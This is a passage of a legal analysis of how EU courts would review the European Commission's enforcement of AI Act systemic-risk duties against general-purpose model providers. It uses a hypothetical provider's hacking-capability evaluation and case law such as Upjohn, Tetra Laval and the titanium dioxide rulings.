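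The drafting history doesn't help providers either. Parliament's version required the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final Article 9(5) omits "reasonably". Article 55 contains neither version of the phrase.

### The provider's own criteria

The best support for the deferential view is that, under the Code, providers write their own acceptance criteria. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that they must do so in advance, which is meant to stop them from loosening the criteria just before a release. METR (2025) has published a template Framework with example language and placeholders for providers to fill in.

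Measure 3.4 of the Code also lets providers choose how to express a risk estimate, whether as a probability distribution or as a label such as "moderate" or "critical". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that different ways of combining the two can lead to different outcomes. Two careful companies could therefore reach opposite findings from the same test results without either making a mistake. The Commission assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025, so it would be odd for it to later fault a provider for making a choice that the Code leaves to providers.

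But the Code limits the provider's choice of tiers. Measure 4.1 requires them to be "appropriate" as well as justified, and the AI Office cannot check whether a tier is appropriate by looking only at the procedure that produced it. Signatories also accept that the chapter is to be read in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The AI Office could use such guidance to narrow the choice further.

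The European Commission's October report on risk responsibility suggests how officials might read the Code. It interprets Commitment 8 by its wording, context and purpose, and also considers *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. Applied to Measure 4.1, that method would make "appropriate" a limit on the provider's choice of tier, since a tier that could be set anywhere would give no protection. The AI Office could let the provider choose the tier within a range and set only the limits of that range. But if it based those limits on its own view of tolerable risk, it would be going further than the deferential view allows.

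*Article 55* grants a presumption of conformity to providers that comply with European harmonised standards, and under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive. CSET therefore went too far when it also described signatories as enjoying a "presumption of conformity", which would strengthen the case for deference. Providers that follow neither the Code nor such a standard are in an even weaker position, because their alternative means of compliance are "for assessment by the Commission". That wording is hard to reconcile with a review limited to whether the provider's judgment was reasonable.

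CSET reports that by July 2025 OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code, while Meta had said it would not sign. The four companies' support suggests that they accept a system in which they write the criteria, but it does not show how closely they think the AI Office may check their work. CCIA Europe's demands on model access and deadlines would make findings harder to challenge, but they concern procedure, not who sets the acceptable level of risk.

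### The missing reference to Article 55

A provider would argue that the legislator deliberately left Article 55 out of Article 93(1)(a), which covers only Articles 53 and 54. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* shows that the drafters named "Articles 53 and 55" when they listed the documents the Commission may request. On this argument, the Commission may read a provider's risk assessment but has no power to order the provider to redo it until the Commission accepts the result.

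The Act's structure gives this some support. Articles 53 and 54 form the section on the general duties of general-purpose model providers, while Article 55 has its own section. Point (a) of Article 93(1) therefore seems to cover the general duties, and point (b), which has stricter conditions, seems to cover systemic risk.

That makes it harder for the Commission to order mitigation, but it doesn't require the Commission to defer to the provider. Point (b) is about the Commission's concern over the risk, so if the Commission has good evidence for that concern, it doesn't also have to show that the provider was unreasonable.

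The Commission can still enforce Article 55 despite the omission. Article 88 gives it exclusive power to supervise and enforce the whole chapter on general-purpose models, including Article 55. It can also fine a provider for infringing "the relevant provisions of this Regulation" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*), although Article 55's duty is so open-ended that it may be a weak basis for a fine.

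The omission is a problem even for the deferential view. A reviewer who checks only the reasoning would normally send a badly reasoned decision back to be redone. If the Commission cannot order compliance with Article 55, it has no obvious power to do that. It would have to go straight to requiring mitigation, imposing a restriction or issuing a fine, unless the provider volunteered to repeat its assessment.

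### Knowing the limit in advance

Legal certainty, a general principle of EU law, requires that people be able to tell what the law demands of them. The AI Act makes that difficult. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, observe that no major framework for AI regulation puts a number on acceptable risk. They contrast this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. If the AI Office could apply an unpublished tolerance, a provider might follow the whole Code and learn the limit only when it received an order.

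The Code's timetable strengthens the complaint. A signatory must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and must give the AI Office unredacted access to it within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office should therefore have the Framework's risk tiers before the model reaches the market, and can object then if it considers them too lax.

This is a good argument against surprising a provider but a weaker one for letting the provider decide, because the authorities could remove the uncertainty by publishing a limit. Levy and Perl propose a similar approach, in which a competent authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies, and engineers then test the system against that figure. Their statistical method measures random failures, not deliberate attacks, so it could not settle a dispute about hacking,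 but having an authority set the limit and engineers test against it could still work.

Until the AI Office publishes a limit, its silence about a Framework probably gives the provider little protection, because EU courts protect a company's expectations only if the authority gave the company precise and unconditional assurances.

The deferential test is not very predictable either. The AI Office needs to compare providers to decide what a competent one could have concluded, and there are few to compare. CSET reported in 2025 that thresholds for acceptable risk appeared to be undefined at almost all of them. Providers can also relax the standards they do have. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite a January 2023 news report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI. If competitors relax their standards together, a lax finding becomes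 one that a competent provider could reach.

### Knowledge and self-interest

The provider built the model and usually knows it better than any official does, so there is reason to listen to it on what the model can do and how to test it. That knowledge is a much weaker reason to let the provider decide how much danger the public should bear, which is the decision that defenders of the deferential view most want to protect. In a 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote, the Commission called judging the acceptable level of risk for society "an eminently political responsibility".

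The provider also has money at stake. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies use their freedom to choose how they assess risk to get a lower risk rating. They are mainly concerned with high-risk AI systems, where a low enough rating frees the company from most of its duties. Signatories to the Code have a similar incentive, since they must not release a model if they find its risk unacceptable.

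The Code's tiers fixed in advance, outside evaluators, and risk managers who do not also run product development help guard against this. But a provider may revise its Framework, including the tiers, as long as it records how and why. When EU courts defer to the Commission on a technical question, they defer to a public body that does not profit from the answer. A provider cannot claim deference on that ground.

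### What the view means for Halden

On this view, Halden's 50% tier is fairly safe from being overruled. If Halden gave sensible reasons for it, the AI Office could not replace it with 30% just because it worries more about hacking. The AI Office's own score of 55% would not be enough to overrule Halden either, because competent testers can disagree about how much effort a real attacker would make.

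Halden's arithmetic is a bigger problem. Halden's model solved 15 of 40 tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 53%, so the test does not rule out that the model can solve more than half of the pool. The 10-point margin has to allow for chance, under-elicitation and later improvements in the model, and it is too small to cover chance alone. Halden had plenty of other tasks to use, and if the model had solved the same share of 64 tasks, the top of the interval would have been just under 50%. A competent provider would probably have noticed that the margin was too small, so the AI Office could reject the finding without deciding how much hacking risk is tolerable.

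Suppose Halden then repeats the test on 200 tasks, with the effort it expects from a well-funded criminal group. The model solves 76 (38%). Halden explains, with evidence, why it considers the AI Office's extra effort unrealistic, and again finds the risk acceptable. The Commission would now have to leave the model on the market without requiring further safeguards, even if its own experts expected some attacker to make that extra effort.

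## The view that the Commission decides for itself and courts correct only clear errors

On this view, the Commission can read the same evidence as Halden, decide that the risk is unacceptable and order safeguards or a withdrawal, even though Halden did careful work. Halden's second test therefore does not end the dispute, as it would if the Commission had to accept every reasonable finding. Halden can go to court, but the judges will step in only if the Commission made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion.

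This view makes two claims, and one could be right without the other. The AI Act gives fairly good support to the first, that the Commission is free to disagree with a provider. The second, that courts correct only clear errors, comes from older cases in other fields, and it is less clear that it applies here.

### The Commission's freedom to disagree

The European Commission's *Article 1* lists "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights among the Act's aims. If the Commission had to accept any reasonable finding, the least cautious reasonable provider would in effect set the level of protection for everyone, which is hard to reconcile with that aim. But Article 1 is weak evidence by itself, because it lists support for innovation in the same sentence, specifies no level of risk, and mentions the harmful effects of AI systems, not of the models inside them.

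National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission can therefore compare all providers' findings and hold them to the same risk tolerance, which no single provider can do.

The power to evaluate models directly also counts against deferring to the provider. An official who only had to check whether Halden's report was reasonable would rarely need Halden's source code. A provider can answer that the evaluations only check its facts, so the AI Office could correct Halden's 37.5% score but would still have to accept its 50% tier. However, the condition for a mitigation order in Article 93(1)(b) does not depend on the provider's tier.

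Article 55(2) is the best textual argument for the Commission. It treats providers differently depending on what they rely on:

| What the provider relies on | Effect under Article 55(2) |
|---|---|
| A European harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| An approved code of practice | The provider may use it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published |
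| Neither | The provider must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance, "for assessment by the Commission" |

The drafters included a presumption in the provider's favour only for harmonised standards. In the other two cases, *Article 55* uses the verb "demonstrate", which suggests that the provider has to convince the Commission.

It would be odd if a company could escape the Commission's assessment by signing a voluntary code. Two models with the same capabilities and safeguards would then face different risk tolerances, depending on whether their providers had signed.

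This argument has a gap, because Article 55(2) concerns the means of compliance, such as tests and safeguards, and does not mention how much risk may remain after the provider has used them. It also does not exempt the Commission from the conditions for an order under Article 93, so the Commission cannot order a recall merely because a provider has failed to convince it.

### What following the Code proves

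Samwald and colleagues say that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. They also made it an objective of the Code to enable the AI Office to assess whether providers that rely on it comply, which would be pointless if signing were enough to prove compliance.

Adherence to the Code is good but not conclusive evidence that Halden's process was sound, and much weaker evidence that 50% was an appropriate tier. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission would therefore struggle to argue that a provider who had faithfully followed every measure had used the wrong kind of process. But the Commission assessed the text of the Code, not the tiers that particular companies would later write under it.

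Lawfare reports that the Commission's guidelines also offer signatories "increased trust", while other providers can expect more requests for information. This affects how often the AI Office checks a provider and how much paperwork it asks for, but the office can still act against a signatory if it finds a serious problem.

If the Commission rejects a signatory's finding, it should at least explain why following the Code was not enough. The EU treaties require it to give reasons for its decisions, and a decision that did not address the provider's main evidence would be easy to challenge in court.

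### The rule of limited review

The Court of Justice of the European Union gives the standard wording of the courts' rule in *Upjohn Ltd v The Licensing Authority* (1999). When an EU authority must make complex assessments, it has "a wide measure of discretion", and the EU courts may not replace its assessment of the facts with their own. They check that the authority got the facts and the law right, made no manifest error, did not misuse its powers and did not clearly exceed its discretion.

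In an AI case, the Commission would make a manifest error if it concluded from a hacking test that a model could help build a biological weapon. It would misuse its powers if it withdrew an American model to give European competitors time to catch up. It would clearly exceed its discretion if it tested one of a provider's models and then banned all of them.

The rule goes back to the EU's beginnings in the 1951 treaty on coal and steel. That treaty barred the Court from re-examining how the High Authority, the Commission's predecessor, had evaluated economic facts, unless the High Authority had misused its powers or manifestly disregarded the treaty. The later treaties dropped that restriction, and the present list of grounds for annulling a decision does not mention manifest error. The judges kept a similar rule anyway, and applied it to the Commission's economic assessments in *Consten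 and Grundig*, a 1966 case about the exclusive right to sell a German company's electronics in France. By the time of *Upjohn*, the Court could also cite cases about farm imports, state aid and the EU's ban on British beef during the BSE crisis.

Judges made most of the rule themselves, so they can tighten it without a treaty change. They have done so to some extent, notably in *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case that requires courts to check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent.

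### A sleeping pill in court

*Upjohn* concerned triazolam, an insomnia drug sold as Halcion and available on prescription in Britain since 1978. In July 1991 the UK medicines agency learned from a press report that a woman had killed her mother while under the drug's influence. The UK Licensing Authority suspended the drug that October and banned it permanently in June 1993.

The EU's medicines committee had advised against a total ban on triazolam, and a British advisory commission wanted to withdraw only the higher dose. The people appointed to hear Upjohn's side concluded that the benefits of both doses outweighed the risks. The Licensing Authority gave detailed reasons for rejecting that conclusion and went ahead with the ban. Three months later the EU committee adopted a report that concluded the drug should stay on sale.

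Upjohn wanted the British courts to examine all the evidence afresh and decide whether the ban was correct. The Court of Appeal asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this, or only a check that the authority could reasonably have reached its decision. The Court of Justice answered that EU law did not require national judges to make a fresh assessment, because EU judges did not make one in similar cases. It added that national courts need not consider scientific evidence that emerged after the ban, because Upjohn could apply for a new authorisation.

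The case is useful to the Commission because a public authority overrode the manufacturer and several groups of experts, and the Court did not require a judge to decide who was right about the drug.

But *Upjohn* set a minimum level of review for national courts reviewing a national authority. Its statement about EU courts helped explain that ruling and did not resolve a dispute about an EU decision. Limited review also does not apply to every question in a technical field. CMS Law-Now's *ECJ Menarini judgement* (2002) describes a later medicines case that depended partly on whether patients might confuse the holder of an authorisation with its local representative. The court referred to *Upjohn*, held that it could still intervene, and found the Commission's decision unlawful.

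The rule is still in force. In August 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) found that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review when it annulled the classification of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a carcinogen. Yet it upheld the annulment because, according to Mayer Brown (2025), the law firm that represented the industry, the EU's scientific committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors. Mayer Brown adds that the Court did not follow its Advocate General, who had called for much narrower review. Bailleux's note on the ruling, by contrast, criticises the Court for being reluctant to perform a genuine review for manifest error. Both readings fit a court that avoids judging the science but checks closely whether the scientific assessment left anything out.

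### Why judges hold back

One reason for courts to show restraint is the Commission's technical expertise. In a judgment on the protection of health and the environment, summarised by the legal database Lexploria, the court reasoned that the Commission needed broad discretion to pursue that objective effectively because it had to make complex technical assessments. Judges are no better placed to design a cyber evaluation than to assess a pesticide. However, this argument depends on the AI Office's own expertise, and would be much weaker if the office knew far less than the provider.

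The science of systemic risk may also leave more room for disagreement than toxicology does. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a "convergence problem" raised by other scholars, in which different disciplines can legitimately model the same systemic risk in incompatible ways and regulators have no principled way to choose between them. Judges have no principled way to choose either, which is a reason for them to leave the Commission's choice alone. But this also makes the manifest error test very easy for the Commission to pass, because almost any result of a defensible method would survive.

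Political responsibility is another reason for courts to limit their review. In a case about trade measures against overseas territories, also summarised by Lexploria, the court said its review must be limited in particular where the institutions have to reconcile divergent interests. Deciding whether to sell a model that helps both security researchers and criminals involves such interests. The Commission answers for its choices to the European Parliament, which can vote it out of office, while judges do not, and should not, answer to anyone in that way.

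The division of powers also supports this view. The Regulatory Review's *Discretion and Judicial Review in European Environmental Law* (2017) explains that this division keeps courts from becoming legislators, though they still fully review questions of law and check the procedure, the reasons and the facts.

These reasons do not all support deference on the same questions. Mendes (2016) found that EU courts had closely scrutinised how the Commission conducted complex technical assessments but had arguably stayed out of its judgments about the public interest. If the courts treated AI in the same way, they would closely scrutinise the AI Office's hacking test but let the Commission decide how much hacking risk is tolerable. The Commission's position would then be weaker than the *Upjohn* formula suggests, because Halden has the most to say about the test.

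Courts have occasionally gone further. Mendes (2023) describes an "outright deferral" by the Court of Justice to the European Central Bank on monetary policy. The bank was making technical judgments about an uncertain future under open-ended rules, much as the Commission would be with AI. But the bank's power to run monetary policy comes from the EU treaties, whereas the Commission's powers over AI models come from ordinary legislation. The deferral was also controversial. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow the Court of Justice's ruling on the bank's bond purchases, partly because it considered that court's review too weak.

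### Whether "acceptable" leaves the Commission a choice

Judges developed this restraint for authorities that the law had given a choice. It is doubtful that the AI Act gives the Commission a choice about acceptable risk, because neither Article 55 nor Article 93 contains the word "acceptable". The word comes from the Code, and the Commission cannot give itself discretion by endorsing a voluntary document. In court, the parties would have to argue from the Act's own words about whether the provider had failed to "mitigate" the risk, whether the concern was "serious and substantiated", and whether the measure was "necessary and appropriate".

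EU judges decide for themselves what words in legislation mean. *Il n'y a pas de lois, il n'y a que des circonstances*, an article on competition law, shows how they can do this while applying only limited review to other parts of the same issue. The court fully reviews the legal definition of a dominant company but gives the Commission leeway over the economic tools it uses to define the company's market. Similarly, a court could decide for itself whether a "serious" concern requires harm to be likely or merely possible, and leave the choice of testing method to the AI Office.

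The question of how much hacking ability is too much falls between the meaning of the Act's words and the results of the test. A provider would say that it is a question of law, as the meaning of the words is. The tolerance has to be the same for every company, so each decision helps to define what the Act requires, and defining that is the courts' job. Courts can also handle open-ended words. In the Bulgarian data breach case, the Court of Justice told national judges to examine for themselves whether security measures were "appropriate".

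But that case began as a claim for damages and did not involve judicial review of a regulator's technical assessment. *Upjohn* is closer. The medicines directive required authorities to suspend or revoke an authorisation if a drug "proves to be harmful" in normal use. Upjohn argued that, because companies could rely directly on this legal criterion, courts had to review its application in full. The Court agreed that companies could rely on it but did not require full review. So an authority can have leeway when it applies a legal criterion to one product. The Regulatory Review notes that applying "best available technology" in environmental law can also carry a margin of appraisal. The duty in Article 55 to use state-of-the-art testing methods is very similar.

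The wording of Article 93 also supports this view. The Commission "may" request measures "where necessary and appropriate", which lets it choose whether and how to act. *Law, policy, expertise*, another article on competition law, notes that the Commission can choose which practices or sectors to focus on, absent manifest errors. But freedom to choose cases is different from freedom to decide whether a legal condition such as "serious and substantiated concern" is met.

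Some lawyers separate technical discretion, which is about finding out what is true, from political discretion, which is about choosing what to do. *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles* lists Philippe Léger, who was Advocate General in *Upjohn*, among those who would keep the distinction. Courts can allow technical leeway because a subject is difficult, but political discretion has to come from the legislator. Mendes (2017), in *Bounded Discretion in EU Law*, criticises the distinction and argues that it has helped to shift authority to the EU's executive bodies. For example, how much hacking risk to tolerate looks like a political choice, but the AI Office could present it as a technical one by writing it into a test threshold.

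The Act's silence is therefore a problem. Hacker and colleagues report a constitutional concern about how much political discretion the Act delegates through its vague notion of systemic risk, and to whom. In finance, by contrast, legislators have given the authorities relatively explicit mandates and indicators. If judges treat the Act's silence as granting discretion, the Commission will set a level of safety that the legislator left open.

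The Commission probably has some discretion, because somebody must decide how much risk is too much, the Act makes the Commission the only public enforcer, and a judge has no better basis for setting the limit. But the courts would still decide for themselves what the conditions in Article 93 mean, even if the Commission described a dispute about their meaning as technical.

### What the view means for Halden

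On this view, the Commission can reject Halden's finding without showing that Halden did anything wrong. It could keep the 50% tier but prefer its own score of 55%, on the ground that a state-backed group might well make the extra effort. It could also accept Halden's score of 38% and decide that even this is too high for unrestricted sale. That second decision would be harder to defend if the Commission had left a competitor's higher-scoring model on the market, because equal treatment is a general principle of EU law.

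The General Court would not choose between the two scores. If both tests had measured the same thing, a gap as large as the one between 38% and 55% would occur by chance only about one time in 20, so the AI Office's extra effort probably explains some of the gap. Judges would leave the authority to decide how much effort a real attacker would make, because that is a technical judgment.

Halden could still win on narrower grounds. If the Commission ignored the 200-task test, the titanium dioxide ruling suggests that the court could annul the decision for leaving out a relevant factor. The court would also check the AI Office's count. If the logs showed that the model had failed three of the 22 tasks marked as solved, the score would fall to 19 out of 40, or 47.5%, and the Commission could no longer say that the model had exceeded Halden's own tier.

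EU courts normally judge a decision on the facts as they stood when the authority took it, so Halden would need to finish its second test before the Commission adopted the order, and it might have only 10 working days' notice. Upjohn could apply for a new authorisation when new science appeared, but Halden has no authorisation to apply for. Articles 90 to 94 also contain no procedure for lifting an order, so Halden would have to ask the Commission to reconsider and then challenge any refusal.

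## The view that the Commission must prove its case to a court that examines the evidence

On this view too, the Commission may disagree with Halden, but it must defend its own finding in court. The judges check the Commission's evidence and follow its reasoning from the test results to the order, but they don't decide how dangerous the model is. If the evidence is wrong or incomplete, or doesn't support the conclusion, Halden wins, even if the conclusion might have been right.

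Supporters of this view can accept that EU courts overturn technical judgments only for manifest errors. They argue that since 1991 the courts have made it much easier to show such errors and have required the Commission to prove that it used its discretion properly.

### A microscope in Munich

Between 1979 and 1981 the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope. Scientific instruments were free of customs duty unless a manufacturer in the European Community made one of equivalent scientific value. German customs demanded 31,110 marks in duty, and in 1983 the Commission backed them by deciding that a Philips microscope was equivalent. Germany's Federal Finance Court doubted that courts should still review such decisions only for manifest errors, and asked the Court of Justice whether the 1983 decision was valid.

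In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice agreed that the Commission needed discretion to make complex technical evaluations. But it held that this discretion made procedural rights even more important, because a court could check whether the Commission had a proper basis for using it only if those rights were respected. The Commission had to examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned, and give adequate reasons.

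The Commission had failed on every count. It admitted that it always followed the opinion of a group of experts because it had no other information about the instruments, yet nothing showed that these experts knew enough about chemistry, biology or geography. The university knew best what its microscope had to do, but the procedure gave it no chance to explain this to the experts. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The Court declared the later decision invalid without ruling on whether the two microscopes were equivalent.

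These duties apply directly to the AI Office. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights now requires EU institutions to act impartially, hear people before acting against them and give reasons. If the Commission used outside experts to test Halden's model, a court could ask whether those experts knew enough about hacking. The Court also held that the right to be heard covers, "where necessary", the documents the Commission took into account. Halden could rely on this to ask for the test transcripts even in a withdrawal case, where the implementing regulation gives it no access to the file.

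The case is a limited precedent for the AI Act. The customs rules allowed the Commission to refuse the exemption only if its investigation had established "for certain" that an equivalent instrument existed. The Act requires only a "serious and substantiated concern" for a mitigation order, so the Commission could satisfy a court with less evidence.

### Cartons, bottles and the quality of evidence

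In October 2001 the Commission blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, the group behind Tetra Pak drinks cartons, and Sidel, a leading maker of machines for plastic bottles. It feared that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to win customers for Sidel's machines. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, annulled the ban a year later. The Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had demanded "convincing" evidence and had taken it upon themselves to decide the whole case afresh.

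The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in February 2005. In a passage that Quack, Ehlermann and colleagues (2005) quote in *Antitrust and Competition Law Update*, the Court said that EU courts must establish whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent. They must also check whether it contains all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusions. EU courts have since used this test for scientific assessments as well.

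The last part of the test matters most for AI, because true statements may still not support the conclusion drawn from them. The AI Office might correctly report that a model solved 22 hacking tasks, but if all of them involved old software with known flaws, the result would be weak evidence that the model could break into a well-defended bank.

The Court also said that the Commission had to make predictions "with great care". The feared harm lay years ahead and depended on what Tetra Laval would do after the merger. The chains of cause and effect were therefore "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish", which made the quality of the evidence particularly important. Claims about systemic risk often depend on a similar chain. For example, after a model solves test tasks, a criminal must obtain it and evade its safeguards, the same skills must work against a real network, and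 the damage must then spread. A provider would ask the Commission for evidence on every step.

According to Agence Europe (2005), the Court of Justice found that the lower court, the General Court, had properly explained why the Commission's evidence was "insufficient, incomplete, insignificant, inconsistent". Quack and colleagues concluded that the General Court would in practice have the last word on the Commission's evidence. They were Tetra Laval's lawyers, but the way the Court of Justice handled one of the Commission's complaints supports their conclusion. Advocate General Tizzano, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, thought the General Court had replaced the Commission's forecast of plastic bottle sales with its own. The Court of Justice rejected that point in two short paragraphs because the General Court could base its findings on material in the Commission's own decision.

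Tizzano had also suggested that the Commission had to approve a merger in the "grey area" where its effects were especially hard to foresee. The Court did not adopt this idea, so *Tetra Laval* does not establish that the company wins whenever future effects are uncertain.

### What has to be likely

In 2016 the Commission stopped the mobile network Three from buying its British rival O2. The General Court annulled that decision in 2020, holding that the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition. The Court of Justice disagreed and sent the case back. It held that the standard of proof could not be particularly high because the Commission's analysis concerned the future (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court must rule once more*, 2023, press release on the *CK Telecoms* judgment).

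Clifford Chance's *The EU Court of Justice's CK Telecoms judgment* (2023) says that a complex theory of harm does not by itself change the standard of proof. When the Commission predicts a complicated harm, it must therefore take more care over its analysis, but it doesn't have to be more certain that the harm will occur.

The competition law scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, in Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), reads the judgment as setting a "more likely than not" standard of proof, whether the Commission approves a merger or blocks it. He stresses that *Tetra Laval* remains good law. The Court did not follow Advocate General Kokott's proposal to limit the review of merger decisions to manifest errors. The Commission has a margin of discretion only on economic matters, when it applies the law to the facts. Judges interpret the legal concepts themselves, regardless of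 the Commission's guidelines.

The judgment also helped the Commission, because the Court faulted the General Court for examining the disputed findings without assessing them as a whole. Halden could not win by discrediting one test if the remaining evidence still supported the order.

Companies also do not often win. Noerr's *European Court of Justice backs up European Commission's tough approach* counts *CK Telecoms* as only the sixth case in which EU courts annulled a merger ban, and the Court of Justice set that annulment aside. But the Commission has blocked only a few dozen mergers since 1990, so six is not a small share.

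The "more likely than not" standard needs some adjustment for AI. In merger law, the Commission must show that a merger would more likely than not significantly impede competition, whereas the AI Act requires a serious and substantiated concern. If the Commission had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it could do nothing about a model with a 2% chance of enabling a biological attack, even though that would surely be a serious concern. It makes more sense to apply the standard to the facts behind the concern, such as what the model can do. No court has yet ruled on this.

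### How a cancer classification fell

The titanium dioxide cases are closer to a dispute about AI testing, because they depended on how an EU committee had judged one experiment. In 2016 a French agency proposed classifying titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. According to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee chose the weaker category of suspected carcinogen by consensus in September 2017. The Commission adopted the committee's classification for powders in which at least 1% of the particles measured 10 micrometres or less.

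Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued. Five member states, the agency, the European Parliament and the Council supported the Commission in court.

The committee had relied heavily on the Heinrich study, in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling the powder. Rats that inhale too much dust can no longer clear it from their lungs, and tumours may then result from the overload, whatever the dust is made of. The committee therefore had to check whether the overload in the study was acceptable, which required calculating the powder's volume in the lungs by dividing its mass by its density.

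The committee calculated the powder's volume using the density of separate particles. But nano-sized particles of titanium dioxide tend to clump together, and the gaps in the clumps make them less dense than the particles themselves. If the clumps were half as dense, the powder would take up twice as much space as the committee had calculated.

In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the press release on that ruling, explains why the judges considered the error manifest. The committee had not considered what the tested particles were like, that they clumped, or that the clumps were less dense and so took up more room. Its finding that the overload was acceptable was therefore "implausible". The Commission made the same error by following the committee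 on a study that was decisive for the classification. It probably mattered that using the density of separate particles, which is always higher than that of the clumps, could only make the overload look smaller.

The General Court gave a second reason. The law allows this classification only for substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer, and the judges held that the danger here came from large amounts of small particles building up in the lungs.

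France and the Commission appealed. Fieldfisher's *Titanium Dioxide* (2025), a law firm's article that welcomes the outcome as a win for industry, quotes Advocate General Ćapeta's February 2025 opinion: "The courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists." In her view, the committee had known about the clumping and still chosen the standard density, and the General Court had simply disagreed with that choice. She conceded that the committee had not explained itself clearly, but did not think this proved it had ignored anything. She thought judges could still annul a classification if the option chosen was "scientifically impossible".

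On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed both appeals. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) explains that the General Court overstepped by judging the density for itself, which required a scientific assessment, but that the committee's omission still justified the annulment. The Court did not need to examine the General Court's second reason. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) records the annulment and the dismissal of the appeals.

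The Court of Justice and its Advocate General, Ćapeta, agreed that judges should not choose the density, but they differed over what to do when a committee's opinion does not explain a choice. Ćapeta gave the committee the benefit of the doubt. The Court held that authorities "must be able to show" judges that they considered everything relevant, even when the science is uncertain. It found nothing in the opinion to show that the committee had taken the clumping into account when choosing the density.

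The Court placed a burden of proof on the authority. EU law presumes that the Commission's decisions are lawful, so a company that sues normally has to show the error. But when the question is whether the Commission considered an important factor, its failure to mention that factor in the decision counts against it. This is the best evidence that the Commission must prove part of its case.

### Whether judges end up doing science

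*Understanding Limits of Judicial Review in CL* (2014) reports that the courts have come to scrutinise competition cases more intensely over time, although the law still leaves the choice to the Commission where there is no right or wrong answer. Mendes's findings on technical assessments are similar.

Critics answer that judges cannot examine the evidence this closely without acting as scientists themselves. *Titanium dioxide*, a commentary by the law firm Altius, describes the General Court's role as a "negative" review, in which it may identify manifest errors but may not determine the correct technical result. Altius admits that the line is subtle, because finding an error often requires considering what determines the right answer. The judges had to accept that clumps mattered to the calculation before they could fault the committee for ignoring them, and that is itself a scientific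 judgment.

Bailleux also finds the line unconvincing, but he would draw a different one. He would have judges intervene when an assessment defies logic or departs from mainstream science, and defer to the EU's experts where scientists genuinely disagree.

That approach works for a pigment, since scientists agree that its particles clump. It would protect a provider less in a dispute over AI testing, where there is much less mainstream opinion to depart from. If competent testers disagree about how intensively to test a model, judges who followed Bailleux would mostly let the AI Office's choice stand.

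In an opinion in a banking case, which a reader quotes on Chillin'Competition, Advocate General Emiliou warned judges against limiting their review just because the facts are difficult or take specialist knowledge to establish. He would call an assessment complex only if reasonable, well-informed people could disagree about it, for instance because it depends on a model or a value judgment. By that test, deciding how much effort a realistic attacker would make is complex, but counting the tasks an AI model has solved isn't, however technical the logs are.

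The fear that judges will decide scientific questions is partly justified, since they cannot find a gap in an assessment without knowing roughly what belongs in it. But courts already decide such questions in patent and medical negligence cases, and an authority that nobody can question on technical grounds would be worse.

A more serious weakness is that good drafting may help the Commission pass close review. The titanium dioxide classification might have survived if the committee had added a page explaining why it used the standard density despite the clumping. The AI Office's lawyers will probably respond to the judgment by writing decisions that mention every objection. The court would then have to decide whether the answers are plausible, which is an easier test for the Commission to pass.

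### What the view means for Halden

The *Tetra Laval* test would lead the court to ask five questions about an order against Halden:

| What the court checks | Question about the order |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Did the model really solve all 22 tasks? |
| Reliability | Would another 40 tasks from the same pool give a similar score? |
| Consistency | Does the score fit the Commission's other evidence, such as reports of real attacks? |
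| Completeness | Did the Commission consider Halden's 200-task test and its safeguards? |
| Support for the conclusion | Does solving these tasks show that attackers could do serious damage? |

Suppose the court asks whether it is more likely than not that the model can solve over half of the whole pool when testers put in as much effort as the AI Office did. If the 40 tasks were a random sample, and nothing else was known about the model's ability, a score of 22 would make that probability about 73%. That is enough for "more likely than not", though perhaps not for the "strong probability" that the Court of Justice rejected. If the logs showed that three tasks marked as solved were failures, the score would drop to 19 and the probability to about 38%. The Commission would then have failed to prove that the model exceeded Halden's tier.

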